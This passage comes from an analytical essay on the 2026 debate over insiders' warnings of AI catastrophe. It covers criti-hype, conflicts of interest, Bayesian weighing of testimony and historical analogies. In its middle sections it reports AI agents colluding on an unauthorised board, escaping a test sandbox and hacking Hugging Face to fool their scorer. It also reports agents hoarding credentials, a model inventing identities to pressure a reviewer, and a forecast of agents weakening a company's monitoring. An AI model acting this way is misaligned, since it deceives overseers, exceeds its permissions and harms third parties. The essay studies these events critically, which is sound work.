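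The signatories did not predict a catastrophe or ask anyone to slow down yet. Because so many people signed it, the letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of development is common inside the companies. But it does not show how likely the signatories think a disaster is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

Jacob Coxon went much further on 8 September. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry, saying both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

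Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries of it. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. He favoured agreements between American companies to control the pace of development. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

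Coxon could report from experience that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private, though NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) observes that outsiders cannot verify this. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what growing pressure would lead it to do. His warning was therefore mostly a forecast about incentives, which an economist who had never worked in AI could also have made.

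Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that the estimate was his own, not the company's. In a further post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

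Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is better evidence than his percentage, which attracted most of the attention. He runs the work he was describing, so he is in an excellent position to know whether a plan exists. He also had no obvious reason to say there was none, since his employer was preparing to sell shares. His estimate of the chance of extinction depends on many things he cannot observe, including how fast AI will improve, what governments will do and whether someone finds a plan in time.

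On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about the 10% figure on the BBC's Newsnight. He said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible one, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He thought it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. He named cyberattacks, engineered viruses and manipulation as possible routes to disaster, and said an AI could cause chaos "just by talking to people". Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he had also shortened his forecast for AI that outthinks people. He once expected it in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer.

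Hinton takes the danger seriously because people have never created anything more intelligent than themselves, so they have no experience to draw on. That is a reason not to rule out disaster, but it doesn't support any particular probability. The 50% that Garton Ash had attributed to him in August is consistent with his answer on Newsnight, which was about a chance above 10%, but both figures reflect ignorance rather than measurement.

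Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Unlike the others, he gave reasons that outsiders could at least partly check. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He did not explain how he arrived at that timeframe.

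He also had to explain why he wanted to slow down now when he had seen little sense in it in 2023. He argued that a delay is useful only if researchers can do something with it, and that trying to solve alignment with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so he thought researchers could study those behaviors directly and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

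Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown would not give it the lead.

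His first reason later gained some support when METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Insiders' claims are probably most useful for showing outsiders what to look for.

Commentators often left such reasons out. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist who writes for Arab News, argued that the statements by Coxon and Hubinger matter because both men know the industry's technology and incentives. His conclusion was moderate, since he called the scenarios speculative and asked for international inspectors. But readers of such a column don't learn what the insiders saw that worried them.

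### Advertising by alarm

Ioan Marc Jones defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". On this view, a warning that a product could end civilisation also promotes the product as powerful, and costs less than an advertisement. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeated round numbers for the risk of extinction and seldom asked for evidence. He adds that calls for regulation may be attempts to burden smaller rivals with costs that only the leading companies can afford.

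Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, lists other ways talk of doom helps technology companies. He says it makes their software look more capable than it is, builds support for laws that protect them from competition, distances executives from their own bad decisions and distracts the public from harms such as pollution and lost work. He also writes that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence" and notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

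Some of this criticism is inaccurate. Coxon had spent a total of three years at the two companies, and his posts were about future systems, although Bode suggests they were about software that had already become sentient. Jones wrote in October that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. He was right about the strong sense of the term, but companies had already published evidence of the weak one, and METR's report added more a month later.

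But the extinction estimates do lack evidence. Neither Hubinger's number nor Hinton's came with a calculation, and Jones is right that repeating them doesn't make them more reliable. Jones also sees a serious risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. He fears that inflated warnings will make the public ignore these dangers, so his position is closer to Coxon's than his tone suggests.

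Criti-hype explains some warnings better than others. A company about to list its shares has an obvious interest in saying that its technology will soon transform everything. But saying that it cannot control the technology and has no plan for doing so could frighten customers, invite regulation and help a plaintiff in court. Hubinger said both, and commercial motives explain only the first claim.

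Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf adds that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants governments to require of others.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits in its offices and earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for a job there, and that if the industry's own funders match the salaries instead, the evaluators will depend on those funders. Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent, works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

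In November, Amodei (2026) answered part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws that would make embedded evaluators compulsory and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and said the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

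Karpf infers Amodei's beliefs from his actions, and in this case the inference is weak. Someone who expects rivals to build the technology anyway, and less carefully, could sincerely fear it and still keep building. But that defence would justify staying in the race at almost any level of danger, as long as a worse competitor exists. Coxon called it a "hubristic gamble", and readers cannot tell from Anthropic's conduct alone whether the company is acting on this reasoning or using it as an excuse.

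### Warnings that cost something

Insiders' defenders reply that some of them make sacrifices to give their warnings. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their first shares vest, and that he left after four. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Bode claims that Coxon had already made "a small fortune", but gives no figure. Even if that is true, past earnings would not give him a reason to advertise companies he was leaving. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

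Coxon's loss of his shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people are often wrong, and the loss doesn't make him better at predicting what AI will do by 2030. Bode raises the question of Coxon's judgment when he notes that Coxon agreed on Fox News with Donald Trump's view that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. That might count against Coxon as a judge of large risks, though not as a witness to what his colleagues say in private.

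A second reply is that a warning in a prospectus is harder to dismiss as publicity than a post on X. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. But the law also gives lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of, because an omission can be costly and an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing. A sentence about losing control of AI would therefore show that the lawyers considered the danger worth mentioning, but not that they thought it likely. A specific disclosure, such as a description of a safeguard that failed, would be more informative. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic first filed its draft confidentially. The public therefore could not read it during the September debate.

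The third reply is that many people outside the companies agree. Bengio is an academic, Hinton no longer works for Google, and surveys of AI researchers include many who work outside the few firms that build frontier models. This agreement is the best answer to the charge of advertising, since a professor with no shares in an AI company has no product to promote. It is a weaker answer to critics who object to the choice of experts.

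### Who counts as an expert

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". An essay in the British magazine Prospect develops her point, arguing that interviewers treated people from the AI industry as authorities, whether they were enthusiasts or alarmists, and labelled other scholars "sceptics", if they invited them at all. When Hinton said that a 10% chance of extinction was not unreasonable, Derbyshire could only reply "Wow" and then "Oh my God".

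Philip Ball, a science writer, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith but argues that their jobs added nothing to what they said. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which everyone had already read about. Ball writes in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that he could have invented that story without any "inside knowledge". Nobody asked Hubinger how he had reached his number, which Ball thinks he made up.

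Ball also warns against treating prize winners as authorities on everything. Senator Bernie Sanders told Newsnight that only a "moron" would ignore experts such as Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. Ball replies that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. He applies the same standard to optimists, pointing out that drug developers do not take seriously Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

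His objection is most convincing when the extinction claim is broken into parts. Hubinger knows more than almost anyone about whether today's alignment methods work. A virologist knows more than he does about whether a virus designed by a machine would survive in a laboratory or spread among people. Engineers who run power grids know how quickly the grids could recover from an attack, and political scientists have studied whether rival powers keep agreements. The 10% figure depends on all of these questions, and Hubinger's job qualifies him to answer only some of them.

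Ball goes too far in suggesting that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. It may make them less reliable when they forecast the importance of their own products, since self-interest and enthusiasm both encourage them to overstate it, but not on factual questions about what happens inside the companies. He also dismisses Hubinger's estimate by saying that this is "not how probabilities work", but people do assign probabilities to events that have never happened, as a way of saying what odds they would accept. Such a number can be meaningful, but it deserves weight only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions or shows how he reached it. Hubinger's post provided neither a record nor an explanation.

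### Interests on every side

The companies have the largest financial interests in this debate. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in the autumn of 2026, and Karpf cites a report that Anthropic would tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. The companies also spend money on opposing sides in politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation by individual states, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours safeguards.

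The same commercial motive can support opposite accusations. Bode thinks executives exaggerate the danger to make money. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, Hinton told The Guardian in November that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sam Altman understand the danger and don't care, because they prefer the money. Since both accounts assume greed, the motive alone doesn't show which is correct.

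News organisations have interests too. Roose told his readers that The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Two months later the paper agreed to license its articles to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. OpenAI has licensing deals with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, and with the Financial Times, The Guardian and The Washington Post. A lawsuit might make a paper harsher on AI companies and a licence might make it gentler, though neither shows that an editor changed a story. Publishers also have a reason to run alarming stories, with or without such deals, because alarm attracts readers.

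Philanthropists pay for some of the reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters and funds their placements in newsrooms, has received money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Both also fund work on existential risk, and the institute organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The center says its donors have no control over what its reporters write. Their money can still affect coverage, because a newsroom with a funded AI reporter will publish more stories about AI, and a funder can choose which kinds of journalist to train.

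The critics have financial interests too. Bode opened his attack with a request for paid subscriptions. Jones's article appeared on the website of Pull The Plug, a campaign that was seeking donations and recruiting for a march. The money involved is tiny compared with a stock-market listing, but a writer whose readers pay for scorn about the industry has some reason to supply it. Knowing about these interests helps readers decide which claims to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

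### Weighing testimony with numbers

Bayes' rule applies to warnings as it did to the Riemann proof. Let *p* be the reader's belief in the danger before hearing the warning. Let *a* be the probability of hearing such a warning if the danger is real, and *b* the probability of hearing it if the danger is not real. The new belief is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose a reader starts at 10% and *a* is 0.8. If insiders would often sound the alarm even without a danger, because alarm sells or because their colleagues expect it, *b* might be 0.5, and the belief rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45), or about 15%. If insiders would seldom raise a false alarm, *b* might be 0.1, and the belief rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that two readers can agree on what Coxon said and on how likely a real danger would be to produce a warning, yet reach very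 different conclusions because they disagree about how common false alarms are.

Most objections to insiders are arguments that *b* is high, and most replies are arguments that it is lower. The calculation also shows how much a personal sacrifice can help. If the 0.5 consists of 0.2 for salesmanship and 0.3 for honest error, a warning that costs the speaker money removes the salesmanship and lowers *b* to 0.3. The belief then rises to about 23%, which is well above 15% but far below 47%.

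The number of people who could have given the warning also matters. If an industry posed no danger but each of its 5,000 researchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm in a given year, the probability that at least one would do so would be above 99%. News media will report that person and ignore the thousands who stay. A single resignation, however sincere, is therefore weak evidence, and the proportion of insiders who are alarmed is much stronger. The July letter comes closer to measuring that proportion, though on a milder claim.

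Several warnings can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. If two people reach the same view from separate evidence, the second warning multiplies the effect of the first. The second warning adds nothing if that person got the view from the first, or if both got it from the same friends. The table again uses a starting belief of 10%, with *a* at 0.8.

| Warnings heard | Belief if false alarms are common (*b* = 0.5) | Belief if false alarms are rare (*b* = 0.1) |
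|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 47% |
| Two, fully independent | 22% | 88% |
| Four, fully independent | 42% | 99.8% |
| Four that repeat one shared belief | 15% | 47% |

So a reader who treats a shared belief as four separate discoveries can go from doubt to near certainty based on one opinion.

The September warnings were far from independent of one another. Hubinger was answering Coxon, who worked for the same company. Derbyshire asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure, so Hinton was judging that number rather than giving his own. Amodei runs the company that employed Hubinger and Coxon, and his title echoed the name of the July letter. Karpf describes AI safety as a very small world, which includes METR, the obvious candidate to check Anthropic's claims. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, told Roose in San Francisco that belief in AGI within the decade had become "a near-consensus".

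Agreement within a small field can come from shared evidence. Virologists know each other too, and people don't discount their warnings about a new virus for that reason. It would help to know whether insiders became alarmed because of what they saw at work or took the job because they were already alarmed. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. A workforce recruited this way would include many worried people even if they saw nothing worrying at work.

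Coxon's own account also supports this. He said that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. Staff at both companies work with some of the most advanced models, so if he is right, access to those models does not by itself cause the alarm. Anthropic's staff may have understood something that their rivals overlooked, or they may have already held the belief when they joined.

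Hinton's testimony is more independent than it first appears, despite how Newsnight asked for it. He spent decades building the technology and expected human-level AI to be far away, then shortened his forecast twice. A view is more informative when someone changed his mind to reach it than when he always held it, because the change suggests that he responded to new evidence. Readers would need to know what that evidence was to make full use of his testimony.

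## Arguing from incidents and historical comparisons

Insiders who fear losing control of AI often cite the July attack on Hugging Face, as both Coxon and Amodei did in September. Outsiders can investigate an incident, unlike a forecast, because it has already happened. But commentators use the attack to make claims about systems that do not exist yet, and many support those claims by comparing AI with an older danger such as nuclear weapons.

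### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent had to break into an assigned program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had carried it out.

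Garton Ash mentions agents from Anthropic and Meta that also got out of their test environments. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person reviewing it.

Much of the commentary appeared before METR and OpenAI published their findings on 26 August. The Associated Press joked that "to be fair, James Cameron did warn us", a line that Machine Learning Times reprinted. On 27 July, McGee (2026) wrote in *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’* that the world was getting "uncomfortably close" to an agent that eliminates a person who stands in the way of its task.

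### Two frames

In September, the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI* that AI was "beginning to manifest a will of its own", and he wanted to slow it down until people could be sure of controlling it. Garton Ash also cites the attack in support of a slowdown. He slightly overstates the insiders' July letter when he says it called for one, since the signatories asked only for the means to bring one about. Richman (2026) was still using the same frame on 27 November in *Are we asleep at the AI wheel?*, a reader's essay in Newsday, which gave the attack as an alarming example of AI "going rogue".

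*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial published on 12 October, makes the opposite case. It appeared in The Korea Times, but its last line credits Bloomberg as the publisher and Tribune Content Agency as the distributor. A note under another editorial from Bloomberg (2026) explains that its editorial board publishes the views of the editors, so the argument is that of Bloomberg's editors.

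The table sorts the two readings by Entman's four functions of a frame.

| Function | Early sign of lost control | Failure of oversight and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Agents pursue aims nobody gave them and get around controls | A company ran a risky test without proper containment or monitoring |
| Cause | Companies and countries race to build agents they don't understand | Weak test environments, missing monitors and neglected warnings |
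| Moral judgement | Carrying on at this pace is reckless | AI companies are responsible for their products and the harm they cause |
| Remedy | Slow down until control is assured | Standard security practice, outside audits, disclosure of incidents and clear liability |

Commentators agree more on remedies than on diagnoses. Like people who fear losing control of AI, the Bloomberg editors want Congress to fund alignment research and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially. The two groups disagree about whether development should continue at full speed in the meantime.

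### Checking the frames against the investigations

In July most people thought the agents wanted the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers and had not meant to do damage. METR revised the first part of this account. The agents had already worked out how to generate the right answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that software. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

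Cheating on a test falls far short of having a will of one's own, which counts against Friedman's description. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. This is a small example of Hinton's prediction that agents would find power useful whatever goal people gave them.

The agents' instructions count against the view that nothing went astray. Before the August reports, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that no agent had gone rogue, because hacking into servers is exactly what such systems are designed to do. But OpenAI had told each agent to exploit one specific weakness in one program and warned that any other method would fail. Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One held back for that reason, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute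 deadline. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals.

OpenAI had also made trouble more likely by setting tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Archer (2026) argues in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, that the agents' behavior shows a limit of current AI. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back when its plan became absurd, while a language model can only continue the story it has started. But some agents did step back, and a few called the attack unethical and refused to join. Even if Archer and Suhendra are right, many people are afraid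 of just this kind of agent, one that never checks whether its task still makes sense.

The evidence on safeguards best supports the Bloomberg editors' position. OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives its customers. When it later added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was also not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning, which would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A team at the company had noticed the message boards and unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

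But the editors also wrote that follow-up analyses had traced the incidents mainly to oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can mitigate. The August reports don't quite support this. METR did not assess the safeguards. OpenAI blamed both the missing safeguards and the models' misaligned behaviour, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarised as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI had tested the enclosure beforehand, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown weaknesses. Standard containment might therefore have failed anyway, though monitoring would probably have limited the damage.

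In his Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Hiltzik went further than the editors and wrote that such systems are still under their handlers' control. But OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hiltzik also wrote that OpenAI disabled its guardrails to see what would happen without them, but it did so to measure how capable the models were.

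Other critics object to the word "rogue" because it shifts the blame. According to the AI Now Institute, where she works, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told an interviewer that the framing suits OpenAI because it absolves the company and makes its models look extremely powerful. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, made a similar complaint about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had written of secret AI "civilizations". These critics are right that a dramatic story about machines can draw attention away from missing monitors. But a company can be to blame for an incident and still have lost control of its model.

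### From one incident to a forecast

One well-documented case can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. This one disproves the claim that AI agents would never cooperate without permission or attack a company unrelated to their task. How common the behaviour was depends heavily on which agents one counts. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, only 3.5% joined.

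That rate also applies only to tests with weak safeguards. If ordinary protections cut it by a factor of a hundred, seven agents out of 20,000 would still take part. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a low rate is not very reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents at once. In July, one agent's request for help started the board that the others found.

METR had proposed beforehand what an independent investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, this included whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training had caused the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded both questions, as well as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but its team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. The transcripts were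 so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the team. Government inquiries may fill some of these gaps.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further than the report in a personal essay. In the typical case of cheating known six months earlier, a single agent changed a test or opened an answer file. Compared with that, she wrote, the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled the company.

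Her percentage isn't based on a defined scale, and two points six months apart are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI has published better evidence for her concern. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, unauthorised communication and the more complex kinds of cheating both became more common, which suggests that training was strengthening the behaviour. But OpenAI says it has since changed its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken, and the Bloomberg editors point out that newer models often do better on safety tests. Both trends can be real, because a model that misbehaves less often may do more damage when it does.

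Cotra also says that this may be the last clear warning. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and later ones might try to fool people. That is plausible, but it makes the forecast hard to refute. A year without known incidents could mean that the agents behaved well or that they hid their misbehavior. Investigators with regular access to companies' records would have a better chance of telling which.

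### Hiroshima and uranium

A historical comparison helps with forecasting only if whatever caused the earlier outcome is present again. Garton Ash is more careful about this than his reference to an "AI Hiroshima" suggests, because much of his column explains why the comparison fails. Both cases involve a dangerous technology, a race between rival powers and a need for rules that bind them all. But a few governments controlled nuclear weapons, while he sees AI as ten Manhattan Projects run by competing corporations. There is also no obvious equivalent of mutually assured destruction to restrain the United States and China, and the first AI disaster would hurt some countries far more than others.

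He concludes that even a catastrophe might not bring people together. The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. The comparison is a reason to agree on a slowdown before any disaster, because waiting for a shock to force one could take decades. The July attack is a slight reason for more optimism, because OpenAI paused some training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned run even though the attack killed nobody. But OpenAI acted alone and could reverse those steps, and an agreement among rivals would be much harder to reach.

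In February, RealClearWorld (2026) drew a calmer lesson from the same history, arguing for a regulator and treaties instead of panic. It cited the 1946 law that placed atomic energy in the United States under civilian control. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States wrote its own rules within a year of Hiroshima, while an international treaty took a quarter of a century.

The comparison with uranium enrichment, which Yudkowsky made after the Riemann proof, supports early limits and inspections. Most of the work of enriching uranium is done before it becomes obviously dangerous. If the same is true of AI, a limit set once AI is obviously dangerous would come too late. Making bombs also required enormous plants. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who calculated that 80% of the Manhattan Project's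 budget went on producing uranium and plutonium and only 4% on the laboratory at Los Alamos. Data centres are similarly large and expensive, so inspectors could find and count them.

However, physicists can measure uranium's concentration and know roughly what concentration a bomb needs. AI has no such scale, as the trouble with Pachocki's perplexity limit showed. Enriched uranium is also hard to make and move, while anyone who steals a finished model can copy it. Counting data centres would help control who trains the most powerful systems, but not who runs them afterwards.

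### Covid and the Y2K bug

Friedman compares AI with the September 11 attacks and Covid-19, which he attributes to a failure of imagination, and Shumer also invoked the early weeks of the pandemic. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, uses the pandemic as an example of overreaction. Both sides can use Covid because people disagree about how governments handled it. As in early 2020, it is difficult to take rapid growth seriously while the numbers are small. But epidemiologists could count infections and deaths, and had data from earlier epidemics. The comparison supports acting before the harm is visible, but like Roose's case for preparing early, it is strongest for precautions that require little sacrifice.

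Friedman also cites only disasters that happened. Someone who had covered feared disasters that never arrived might conclude that imagination was the problem. He says he would rather be the boy who cried wolf than be eaten by the wolf, but in the fable nobody comes when the wolf appears because the boy had raised false alarms.

The Y2K bug is the usual example of a predicted disaster that didn't happen. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so people feared widespread failures when 1999 became 2000. A commentary in ITWeb argues that apocalyptic talk made a repairable engineering problem look uncontrollable, and that talk of rogue AI does the same. The comparison supports responding with testing, repairs and coordination. It fits the Hugging Face case fairly well, because OpenAI could identify several faults and begin to fix them.

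The Y2K comparison does not support doing nothing, since Y2K needed a great deal of repair work. Y2K also had a deadline everyone knew and a fault programmers could find by reading the code, and AI has neither. A model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can correct the line that makes it cheat. Unlike the date bug, AI agents can also look for ways around repairs, as the July agents did after OpenAI rebuilt the system that hosted their first message board.

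### Tobacco and climate change

ITWeb uses tobacco and climate change as warnings about the AI industry more than about the technology. Internal documents showed that tobacco companies had worked to weaken public health measures, and researchers found that a major fossil fuel producer's public statements contradicted its own climate projections. AI companies likewise know things about their products that outsiders can't see, and have a commercial interest in how they are regulated. Both comparisons support compulsory disclosure, independent research and keeping the industry from writing its own regulations. The July investigation, in which OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove material, shows why these measures are appealing.

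Unlike tobacco and oil companies, which played down the dangers of their products, several AI companies publicise them. Anyone who expects hidden documents to reveal the same kind of deception has to explain why Anthropic would warn investors about existential risk. ITWeb answers that talk of superintelligence can draw attention away from insecure products and the cost of data centres. Internal records could test this by showing whether executives privately dismiss the dangers they describe in public or, as Coxon claims, are more frightened in private.

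The evidence of harm differs too. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, and climate scientists can check their models against measured temperatures, but no one has comparable data on human extinction. AI also resembles climate change in that every country would benefit if all showed restraint, but each has a reason to let the others go first. This is a reason for an international agreement, although decades of climate negotiations suggest it would be slow to reach and hard to enforce.

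## The case that recent gains change less than claimed

Writers doubt that recent gains in AI will soon transform society for different reasons. Some accept that AI is improving quickly but expect daily life to change slowly. Some expect the improvement to stop. Others think superintelligence is a confused idea, or that talk of it distracts from harm AI does now. A reader can accept any one of these views without the others, so evidence against one may not weaken the rest.

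### Capability is not impact

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the economic argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects. They expect these to take decades, because a better model changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. The software examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

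| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Limited computing power, herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliable output, know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People and firms begin to use the products | Individuals create simple apps | Learning, habits, cost of mistakes |
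| Diffusion | Organisations, norms and laws adapt | Extreme personalisation | Restructuring, regulation, the need for collective action |

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, economists saw little benefit from it in the productivity figures. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

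Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be slow to adopt the next tool.

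The number of people who have tried AI is a poor measure of its effect. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

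Figures from 2026 mostly fit this account. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

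Software is the hardest test for the argument, because programmers have taken up AI faster than almost anyone. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If writing code had been the main obstacle to producing useful software, releases should have risen much more in line with coding activity. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from June 2026 called "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

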